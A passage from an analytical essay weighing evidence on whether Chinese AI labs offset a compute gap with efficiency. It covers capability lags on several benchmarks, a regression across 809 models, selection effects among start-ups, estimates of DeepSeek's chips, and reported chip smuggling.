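| 9 times a year (algorithms improve twofold) | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 13.5 times a year (threefold) | 4.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 27 times a year (sixfold) | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The assumed growth rate for physical compute, 4.5 times a year, is the safer of the two assumptions. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, estimates that compute for frontier training runs has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. Using that figure instead raises the main result only from 2.2 to 2.3.

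The rate for algorithms is much harder to estimate. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimate in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that methods available to everyone became 7.5 times as efficient between their first period, centered on early 2023, and their last, centered on late 2024. That is about 3.5 times a year, close to the assumed 3. But in their results, the whole gain came before mid-2024. Algorithms probably didn't stop improving, so the data may be too noisy to show the pace over a few months.

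The expected lag also depends on which compute gap goes into the formula. The tenfold gap usually refers to a lab's whole budget, but a model's capability depends more directly on its own training run. By Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax put more than twice as large a share of its R&D compute spending into final runs as OpenAI did. A lab with a tenth of OpenAI's budget that divided it as MiniMax did would have about a quarter of OpenAI's compute for final runs. That fourfold gap would by itself produce a lag of more than six months. The lab would have kept up by running fewer experiments, without needing to train more efficiently than OpenAI.

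### How far behind Chinese models are

The average lag of seven months comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that led the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models took between 4 and 14 months to reach the same scores.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind at its release in April 2026. CAISI used a statistical method from educational testing, in which the difference between a model's ability and a question's difficulty determines the chance of a correct answer. V4's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

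V4 looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report. Both results can be accurate, because the gap varies by test. In CAISI's tests, V4 scored 97% on competition mathematics problems, ahead of the 92% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and nearly matched Opus on a test of graduate-level science. But it scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, an unpublished test of translating code between programming languages, and 32% to Opus's 46% on hacking challenges. CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw the results. Developers also can't train for questions they haven't seen, so unpublished tests are better evidence of general ability.

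How cheap Chinese models look also depends on which American models they are compared with. Azhar and Petrovic compared V4's price with that of Opus 4.6, which cost 11 times as much for input and 28 times as much for output. CAISI instead compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model closer to it in measured ability. On seven benchmarks, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive.

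Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused a similar disagreement in July 2026. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, and beat Claude Fable 5 on 12. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested advanced mathematics or cybersecurity.

K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. More than half of that index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems. Scaling01 also estimated K3's score on Epoch AI's index from partial results, and the lag there was longer, at 4.4 to 5.3 months.

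In cybersecurity the difference was larger. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The best American models took control of the software in 20 cases on average, while K3 did not do so in any.

Moonshot released a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. According to a reader's comment on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), it scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, a level GPT-5.5 Pro had passed exactly six months earlier. On a different index, covered in EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), it took 93 days to match an American model.

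The last column below applies the formula to these lags, assuming a tenfold compute gap and 13.5-fold annual growth throughout.

| Model | Measure | Lag in months | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | 8 | 1.8 |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek's choice of tests | 2 | 6.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 | 3.2 to 3.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 | 7.1 to 7.7 |
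| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | The index in EconoTimes | 3 | 5.2 |

Depending on the row chosen, the table can be used to argue that Chinese labs are barely more efficient than American ones (the first row) or that they have nearly closed a tenfold gap (the fourth). The broader measures, which are harder to target in training, mostly give figures between 2 and 4.

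A small difference in scores can also correspond to a long lag. Futurism quotes a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026. If top scores rise slowly, a lead of that size could still take many months to close.

All these lags are measured between public releases, so they exclude models that American labs have finished but not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Scaling01 suggests that longer safety testing in the United States could make the true lag about a month longer than the measured one. If American labs held models back two months longer than Chinese labs, a measured lag of seven months would mean a true lag of nine, and the relative efficiency would fall from 2.2 to 1.4.

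### Comparing models directly

Comparing the estimated training compute of models with similar scores does not require the growth rates. The data behind Epoch AI's estimate of the lag allow several such comparisons.

| Chinese model | American model | Scores | American compute as a multiple of Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Grok 3 (February 2025) | 139.3 and 138.7 | 88 |
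| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 139.3 and 141.6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 145.3 and 139.6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 145.1 and 150.0 | 16 |

The first comparison looks impressive, but Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size. The second is better evidence for DeepSeek, whose model came within about two points of Anthropic's with an eighth of the compute. In the third, Alibaba's model beat an open model from OpenAI that used about the same compute.

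GPT-5 scored five points higher than Kimi K2 Thinking and used perhaps 16 times as much compute, though Epoch AI calls the GPT-5 compute figure speculative. Five points is a substantial difference, since Epoch AI compares eight points with the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also reports that in early 2026 the best open models were eight points, or about four months, behind the best closed ones.

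Together, the comparisons suggest that the best Chinese models of 2025 needed less training compute than many American models at a similar level, but they are weak evidence of the companies' usual efficiency. Alibaba's larger Qwen3-Max used about three times as much compute as Qwen3-235B Thinking and scored the same, so using it in the comparison would have made Alibaba look a third as efficient.

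### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues, who work at MIT, tried to separate what a company does well from what it does with more compute. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, corrected for guessing. The period term measures progress shared by all developers, and the developer term measures how much better or worse a company's models score than their compute and date would predict. The remainder is specific to each model. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

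Dividing a developer's effect, d, by β converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. A developer with effect d gets the same result as a small developer outside the ten major ones would get with 10^(d/β) times as much compute.

By this measure, DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers and Microsoft is 60.5 times as efficient. DeepSeek has the lowest estimate of the ten major developers, below Alibaba's Qwen at about 7 and OpenAI at about 10. But DeepSeek's estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from roughly 0.6 to 8, so Mertens and colleagues can't rule out that DeepSeek was no more efficient than a small developer, or that it was as efficient as Qwen.

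When the comparison was limited to larger models from major developers, OpenAI came out ahead of DeepSeek by a factor of about four, the opposite of what the lag argument predicts. But OpenAI doesn't disclose its training compute, so its position depends on outside guesses.

For Mertens and colleagues, a developer's effect includes not just engineering but also good data and the use of "teacher models", whose own training compute doesn't count toward the student's total. Microsoft's advantage might come from any of these, and the regression can't separate them.

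Efficiency varies widely even among models from the same company. After accounting for compute, date and developer, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If this variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about three in ten models are at least 2.2 times as efficient as is normal for their developer. One impressive model from a Chinese lab is therefore weak evidence that the lab is unusually efficient. Several impressive models in a row, or high scores on many different tests, would be much better evidence.

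In the study's best-known result, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute. The share was 77% for the leading model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% for the leading model in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They conclude that developers without access to the most compute are likely to fall behind at the frontier, even if they can make very efficient smaller models.

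The direction of that result is probably right, but the numbers depend heavily on the choice of starting model and on uncertain compute estimates. Llama 2, the starting point, wasn't really the best model of its period. GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used 26 times as much compute. Starting from GPT-4 would cut the growth in frontier compute from 5,000-fold to about 190-fold. For the end point, GPT-4.5, the study's figure of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later and very large model. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the least certain figures for closed models, compute was still the main driver of progress at the frontier.

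The data also stop before most of the Chinese models in this debate came out, and they exclude reasoning models such as R1. Of the 809 models, 770 share 211 base models, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 809 unrelated models would. The main analysis uses a single benchmark. On a harder mathematics test, the spread among models from the same company grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, but compute still explained about three quarters of performance at the frontier.

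### Can efficiency offset a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that research labor probably can't substitute for compute. A compute-poor lab can invent better methods, copy other labs' methods, or train on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect compute-poor labs to out-invent their rivals, and thinks their rivals can copy them too, since researchers and published ideas move in both directions.

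Copying can still be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a lab that understood a rival's method on the first day would have to train a model. If the leaders' effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year, it would nearly double during a three-month training run.

Epoch AI expects training on American models' outputs to help Chinese labs the most. It guesses that this could shrink a tenfold gap by a factor of several, but not close it. It describes its evidence as limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would change its assessment.

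This judgment is compatible with the claim that Chinese labs are more efficient. A lab would need a relative efficiency of 10 to fully offset a tenfold compute gap and eliminate the lag. A relative efficiency of 2 to 4 would be a real achievement but would still leave the lab four to seven months behind.

The best argument against Epoch AI comes from the trend in the compute gap. By Exponential View's figures, the American advantage in compute grew from threefold in 2023 to nearly eightfold in early 2026. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one in October. With equal efficiency and 13.5-fold annual growth, the lag should have roughly doubled, from about 5 months at a threefold gap to nearly 10 at an eightfold gap.

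By one measure, the capability lag shrank. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open models were 6 to 10 months behind closed frontier models for most of 2025, but that V4 Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 were 4 to 7 months behind, NDTV reported. If the compute gap widened while the capability gap narrowed, Chinese labs' relative efficiency must have risen, and Epoch AI may be underestimating how far it can rise.

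Epoch AI instead guesses that the overall compute gap has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability lag has too. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much compute Chinese labs had, and partly about timing. New chips take months to affect released models, so the full effect of the recent American build-out may not have appeared yet. Tang Jie, Z.AI's chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese models may be widening.

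Even a correct figure for relative efficiency wouldn't show how much of it came from research labor, because the lag also reflects capabilities derived from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or training on American models' outputs. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes these from capabilities based on domestic chips, talent and data.

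Even a relative efficiency of 1 would mean that something had replaced the missing compute. A lab that can run only a tenth as many experiments as its rivals should discover fewer improvements and end up with worse algorithms. If its algorithms are just as good, it must have chosen its experiments better or learned from other labs' results.

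## Selection: judging all constrained labs by the successful ones

DeepSeek became the usual test case for chip controls only after V3 and R1 had succeeded. According to ChinaTalk, even people in China's AI community rarely mentioned it before December 2024. If those models had been mediocre, commentators would have written about another lab or decided that the controls were working.

Studying only the labs that succeeded distorts the conclusions, a problem known as a selection effect. The controls applied to every Chinese developer, so an estimate of how well labs cope with scarce chips has to include the labs that coped badly.

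### The labs that stopped

No one has a reliable count of those labs. In 2024, the Financial Times article *Four start-ups lead China's race to match OpenAI's ChatGPT* reported that more than 260 Chinese companies were trying to match OpenAI and Anthropic. Official registrations of generative AI services rose from 64 in December 2023 to more than 490 by July 2025 (Cui, 2025), and Digital Policy Alert gives 796 for February 2026. But these registrations are for services offered to the public, and few of the companies behind them were training frontier models.

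A more useful group is the seven start-ups that set out to build large general-purpose models: DeepSeek and six better-known companies that the Chinese press called the "six little tigers" (Z.AI, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI). By November 2026, Baichuan and 01.AI had dropped out, according to ITBear's *大模型“六小虎”，现在都活得咋样？* (2026).

In December 2024, 01.AI, founded by former Google China head Kai-Fu Lee, moved its pretraining and infrastructure teams to Alibaba, one of its main investors. Lee denied having sold the teams. In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, he said that only technology giants could afford to train very large models, and that 01.AI would train nothing larger than its existing Yi-Lightning. According to ITBear, the company had decided this internally in May 2024, although Lee was still promising in October never to give up pretraining.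 The Decoder reported that after DeepSeek released R1, 01.AI built its business on DeepSeek's models instead.

Wang Xiaochuan, the former chief executive of the search company Sogou, founded Baichuan, which raised 5 billion yuan in July 2024. In March 2025 Baichuan cut the team that sold AI to financial companies, and in April Wang told staff that the company had spread itself too thin and commercialized too early. It would now concentrate on medicine. ITBear reports that almost all the co-founders opposed the change, and that the staff shrank from about 450 to fewer than 200. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) describes the move as an attempt to survive in a market that DeepSeek had transformed.

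Neither company is a clear case of harm from the chip controls. Baichuan still had money, and Wang's stated reasons were strategic. Lee's main reason was cost, which can drive a start-up out of this business in any country. He also named chip limits and trouble raising money as problems for Chinese start-ups, according to Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025). Scarcity makes chips more expensive, so the effects of cost and chip limits are hard to separate.

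Inefficient models don't seem to explain 01.AI's exit. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, 01.AI's models used compute about 23 times as efficiently as those of small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek's. Among only the larger models, the two companies were too close to tell apart. If 01.AI had thrived and DeepSeek had given up, people could have cited 01.AI's figure as proof that scarcity makes labs efficient.

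### How chance can look like skill

Suppose that 20 equally skilled labs each train one model. Suppose also that efficiency varies among these models as much as it did among models from the same company in the data described in the previous section, where the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the 10th. If the variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, those two percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is

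s = ln(41) / 2.56 ≈ 1.45

On average, the best of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies 1.87 standard deviations above the median. The most efficient of the 20 models would therefore be about

e^(1.87 × 1.45) ≈ 15

times as efficient as the median model. Someone who saw only that model might conclude that its lab had found a way to do without most of its chips, even though its staff were no better than anyone else's.

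Twenty is a guess at how many Chinese developers seriously tried to build a large general model. The result depends more on how widely efficiency varies than on that number.

| 90th percentile relative to 10th | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 times | 5.4 | 15 | 38 |
| 10 times | 2.8 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Fifteen is close to the most that chance could plausibly contribute. The 41-fold spread covers models of all sizes, and labs probably get more predictable results from their largest runs, because they test the design first. Some of the spread also reflects deliberate choices, such as tuning a model for a narrow purpose, and errors in the compute estimates. The calculation also assumes that the labs' results are independent, but Chinese labs borrow heavily from each other, which should make their models more alike.

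The American models in the comparison were also chosen because they did well. If the Chinese model is the best of 20 and the American one is the best of five, chance alone would make the Chinese model look 2.8 times as efficient, rather than 15 times.

But selection could matter even if it were much weaker. In the previous section, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute and a seven-month lag came out 2.2 times as efficient as the leaders. A threefold spread is enough to give the best of 20 labs that advantage over the median, so if the American labs were only average for their own group, chance could explain the whole advantage.

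Luck with one model shouldn't carry over to the next. A lab that came first out of 20 by chance would have only a 1 in 20 chance of doing so again. A famous lab's later models are therefore a fairer test than the one that made it famous. DeepSeek was already famous when it released V4 Pro in April 2026, so people were going to examine the model whether it was good or not. The eight-month lag that CAISI reported implies that DeepSeek was 1.8 times as efficient as the American leaders if it had a tenth of their compute, or 3.5 times if it had the twentieth that Liang reportedly described. That suggests real skill, but much less than DeepSeek's reputation after R1 implied.

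### DeepSeek's head start

DeepSeek also differed from the other start-ups before the controls had much effect. Its parent, High-Flyer, was one of China's four largest quantitative hedge funds, with a last reported valuation of $8 billion. High-Flyer had used machine learning for trading for years, so it already had engineers who could run large clusters. According to the 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, it had also bought so many of Nvidia's A100 chips early on that, among Chinese companies, only the technology giants could match DeepSeek's stock.

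Fortune (2024) reported that many Chinese companies, including 01.AI, had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the ban, though Lee said in January 2025 that 01.AI owned no such chips and trained its models in the cloud. Besides its early chips, DeepSeek had a parent company that paid for everything and didn't need a product soon. In mid-2024 DeepSeek was the only one of the seven start-ups without consumer apps, and it had taken no outside investment.

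DeepSeek's competitors had to spend money to find customers. In 2024 Z.AI spent 387 million yuan on sales and marketing, more than its entire revenue of 312 million yuan. Serving customers also takes chips away from research. DeepSeek was still devoting more than 70% of its compute to training in 2026, according to an Epoch AI report described in 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*.

In January 2025 the Chinese venture capital firm Shixiang held a closed-door meeting where dozens of researchers, investors and others from the industry discussed DeepSeek's success. According to notes translated by ChinaTalk, they gave much of the credit to the company's focus. DeepSeek had worked on language rather than images and video, and trading profits meant it didn't need commercial success right away. The notes also suggest that it might have done even better with 100,000 or 200,000 chips.

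All seven start-ups faced the chip controls, so the controls can't by themselves explain why DeepSeek did better than the other six. Its money, chips and freedom from deadlines are more likely explanations. Scarcity could still have contributed if it pushed every lab toward efficiency and only DeepSeek had the means to spend months on a new attention design. In that case, other labs would need a backer like DeepSeek's hedge fund to benefit from scarcity.

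In the same mid-2024 interview, almost two years after the first controls, Liang estimated that the best Chinese work needed four times as much compute as the best international work to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training methods, and another to learning less from the data. This was a rough personal estimate, but it covered the country's best work, not just one lab's, and it points to the opposite of what the substitution argument predicts.

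Moonshot's recovery suggests that focus matters even without a hedge fund's backing. The company went 16 months without a new funding round, and its Kimi app's monthly users fell from 21.65 million to 9.03 million during 2025. ITBear reports that it cut products and advertising and put its whole staff to work on K2. The model's success attracted investors again. If investors had lost patience a few months earlier, Moonshot might now be listed with Baichuan as a lab that couldn't keep up, even though its engineers and access to chips would have been the same.

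### Choosing which results to publish

Selection also affects the scores of a single model, because labs run many benchmarks and choose which ones to report in the launch announcement. Suppose a model is an average of eight months behind across 20 benchmarks, with a standard deviation of five months. If the lab publishes only the five benchmarks where the lag is smallest, the average published lag will be about two months, even though every score is accurate.

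The figures in this example are invented, but they resemble those for V4 Pro, which was two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on the tests CAISI chose. Selection of this kind could produce the whole difference, but that doesn't prove DeepSeek left out its bad results. A lab may also choose tests that reflect what it was trying to build.

A lab can also tune a model to a well-known test, for example by training it on many problems of the same type, which raises the score more than it improves the model's general ability. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers did this with mathematics, because efficiency varied much more on a hard mathematics test than on their broader test. If efficiency is estimated from such a test, a lab that mostly specialized will appear to have saved compute. Their own data partly share this problem, since some of the scores,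 especially for large models, came from the developers.

American labs choose favorable benchmarks too, so the practice exaggerates Chinese labs' efficiency only if Chinese labs do it more or their models are more uneven. V4's results in CAISI's tests were uneven, with much stronger performance in mathematics than in programming.

### Several labs have stayed close

One could reply that DeepSeek is no longer the only example. According to Fortune (2026), Z.AI's GLM-5.2 became the Chinese favorite in June 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 displaced it in July. In September, StepFun, a Shanghai start-up that mainly supplies models for phones and cars, released Step 5 Preview. It tied with K3 for second place among the world's open models on Artificial Analysis's index, then slipped to third in October. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 was somewhat further behind, but it ran on Chinese chips.

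Counting DeepSeek, five of the seven start-ups are still training general models. In 2024, Liang predicted that two or three of the other six would survive, and four did.

This greatly weakens the objection. With the full 41-fold spread, the best five of seven equally skilled labs would typically look only 1.8 times as efficient as the median lab, compared with 15 times for the single best of 20. Even the 1.8 figure assumes that the most efficient labs survived, which 01.AI's record casts doubt on. But if the five survivors came from a pool of 20 serious contenders, the figure would be 5.8. The strength of the reply depends on how many other developers tried and failed without attracting attention. *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings on a "culling" of weaker model-makers after DeepSeek's success, but doesn't give their number.

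The successful labs are also less independent than they seem. Kimi K3 uses a version of DeepSeek's latent attention, and LongCat-2.0 adapts DeepSeek's sparse attention. If DeepSeek found these methods partly by luck, the other labs' models benefit from the same luck, and the success of five labs is weaker evidence than it would be if each had succeeded independently.

Money also helped determine which labs survived. Moonshot has raised more than 37.6 billion yuan, the most of any Chinese model start-up, and its K3 model appears to have used about eight times as much training compute as K2. Funding is partly a result of success, because investors favor labs that already have good models. But the surviving labs are also the ones best able to buy or rent chips, so they may have been much less constrained than the labs that left.

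Selection can explain why one lab out of many looks exceptional, but it is a poor explanation for several labs staying within months of the frontier for two years. A better explanation is an advantage the labs share. It could be skilled research labor, but access to more chips than they disclosed, or to the outputs of American models, would also have helped all of them.

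## How much compute the labs really had

The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 is probably accurate, but it covers only the GPU time used to train the model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts that at 2.788 million H800 hours, with 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. That much training takes about 57 days on its cluster of 2,048 H800s.

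The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and gets about 2.5 million hours.

DeepSeek's report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Such experiments can use a lot of compute even for a single step. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI tried four learning rates when fine-tuning its Olmo 3 32B model, running each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Choosing that one setting took about 37,000 chip-hours, seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training.

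The figure also leaves out salaries, the cost of acquiring data, and most of the cost of the chips, since two months' rent is much less than the purchase price. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put DeepSeek's staff at about 150. At $100,000 each, they would cost $15 million a year, nearly three times the figure. SemiAnalysis was confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and estimated the total cost of its servers at $1.6 billion.

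It is therefore fairer to compare V3's $5.6 million with the cost of another training run than with an American lab's whole budget, which runs to billions. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, as Sanderson and colleagues note. At the same hourly price, that would cost about $62 million, or 11 times as much as V3.

### Estimates of DeepSeek's chips

Chip counts are hard to compare because the chips differ in speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts them into H100-equivalents, based on how fast each chip does 8-bit arithmetic. An H800 counts as one, an A100 as about a third, an H20 as 0.15 and a Blackwell B200 as 2.5. The last column of the table below applies these ratios to the main estimates for DeepSeek.

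| Date | Chips | Basis | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10,000 A100s | High-Flyer's purchase before the controls | 3,200 |
| December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek's paper, for one cluster | 2,000 |
| January 2025 | About 50,000 of the Hopper generation | SemiAnalysis's estimate | 24,500 |
| May 2026 | "About 20,000 H-series equivalents" | Minutes of the investor meeting | 20,000 |
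| May 2026 | About 16,000 Huawei accelerators | Transcript of the same meeting | 10,000 |

Among the larger holdings, the evidence is strongest for the A100s. In a 2024 interview with Liang Wenfeng, translated by ChinaTalk, the Chinese journalists also described a reserve of 10,000 of them.

Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. The German technology site heise suggests that he had misunderstood SemiAnalysis's estimate, which counted all Hopper chips, a family that includes the H100, H800 and H20. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and heise gives the remaining 30,000 as H20s. Together, these chips would have had about half the arithmetic speed of 50,000 H100s.

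Even the smaller version is uncertain. Some of the H20s were still on order in January 2025, and DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. The 10,000 H100s are the most doubtful part, because Nvidia could not sell that chip to China without a license. They came from the gray market, according to heise.

The 2026 figures come from the leaked investor meeting, which DeepSeek has not confirmed. According to the minutes Zhang describes, most of the hardware behind the 20,000 figure had arrived in the previous two months. The last row uses Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia Blackwell, as reported by Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. DeepSeek may not yet have received all 16,000.

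### Evidence of Blackwell chips

None of these figures explicitly includes the Blackwells that DeepSeek appears to have used for V4. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarizes a report, based on unnamed sources, that smugglers had supplied some. The smugglers allegedly installed the chips in data centers in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for inspectors to leave, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom" data centers, according to The Decoder.

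In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. According to Arab News, the official would not say how the government knew this, and expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* also provided technical evidence. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, and the pattern of those numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 148, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Faint traces of the starting values survive training, so the researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced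 those traces.

DeepSeek's V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, while V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched the GB200 or GB300. Recent models from MiniMax and Ant Group also matched Blackwell chips. In a search that large, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above the background. The strongest match for each of these models was at least 49 standard deviations above it. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

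This is strong evidence that the labs started these models on Blackwells, and fairly strong evidence that they also trained the models on them, since a lab has little reason to switch to another kind of chip after starting. It does not show where the chips were, because smuggled chips in China or rented ones in Malaysia could have produced the same pattern.

According to The Decoder, the smugglers preferred servers with eight chips, which are easier to move. Nvidia mainly sells the GB200 and GB300 in racks of 72, which fits poorly with the smuggling account and makes V4-Pro and K3 seem more likely than V4-Flash to have started out in a data center abroad. But smugglers may also have moved whole racks or parts of them.

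### Whether the estimates can all be true

Taken literally, the SemiAnalysis estimate and the minutes conflict. If most of DeepSeek's 20,000 H100-equivalents arrived shortly before May 2026, it had fewer than 10,000 in early 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had 24,500 a year earlier, and chips don't wear out that fast.

SemiAnalysis's figure and the minutes conflict less if some of the H20s never arrived, which is plausible because Washington restricted them in April 2025. Without any H20s, SemiAnalysis's figure falls to 20,000 chips. If High-Flyer kept half of those for trading, or if the 10,000 H100s never existed, DeepSeek would have had about 10,000, which is close to what the minutes imply.

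Unemployment Labs estimates from V4-Pro's size and training data that DeepSeek needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000. The central estimate equals 5,000 to 6,250 H100-equivalents, which DeepSeek must have had before it released V4 in April. Together with 10,000 H800s, these chips would make it unlikely that most of the 20,000 arrived in the spring.

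DeepSeek may have rented the Blackwells, in which case Liang could have left them out of a count of its own hardware. He also had a reason not to mention smuggled chips to investors. Or the minutes may be wrong about the deliveries. It is also unclear whether the 20,000 includes the Huawei chips, which would account for up to half of it.

DeepSeek probably had 5,000 to 25,000 H100-equivalents at most points between early 2025 and early 2026. The available numbers don't support a more precise estimate.

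### Stockpiles and lawful purchases

Chinese companies could get compute in several ways besides buying Chinese chips. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk published estimates of how much each one contributed nationwide.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
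| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backward from the compute needed to train and serve Chinese models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk is confident in the total only to within a factor of ten.

Lawful purchases are the best documented, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. China bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, and roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s over the following year. If SemiAnalysis is right, DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 5% of the A100s and 9% of the H800s. Those shares are large but believable for a rich hedge fund that bought early.

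China then bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s, although this conversion understates their value for serving users. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule would allow China to buy up to a million H200s, with more than twice the raw computing power of all the chips it had legally bought before, but few had arrived by August.

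### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two approaches. One starts from indictments and press investigations into missing chips, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each seems to sell.

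Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that the authorities and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The known allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for most of that total.

In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors trace only $510 million worth to China, but they appear to believe that most of the servers went there.

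Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the roughly 50,000 missing chips as allegedly diverted to China, and allows for the possibility that none of them got there.

Megaspeed became the center of several US investigations in late 2026. According to the *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, the same month US and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has not yet charged Megaspeed. It has charged 17 people in six separate smuggling investigations.

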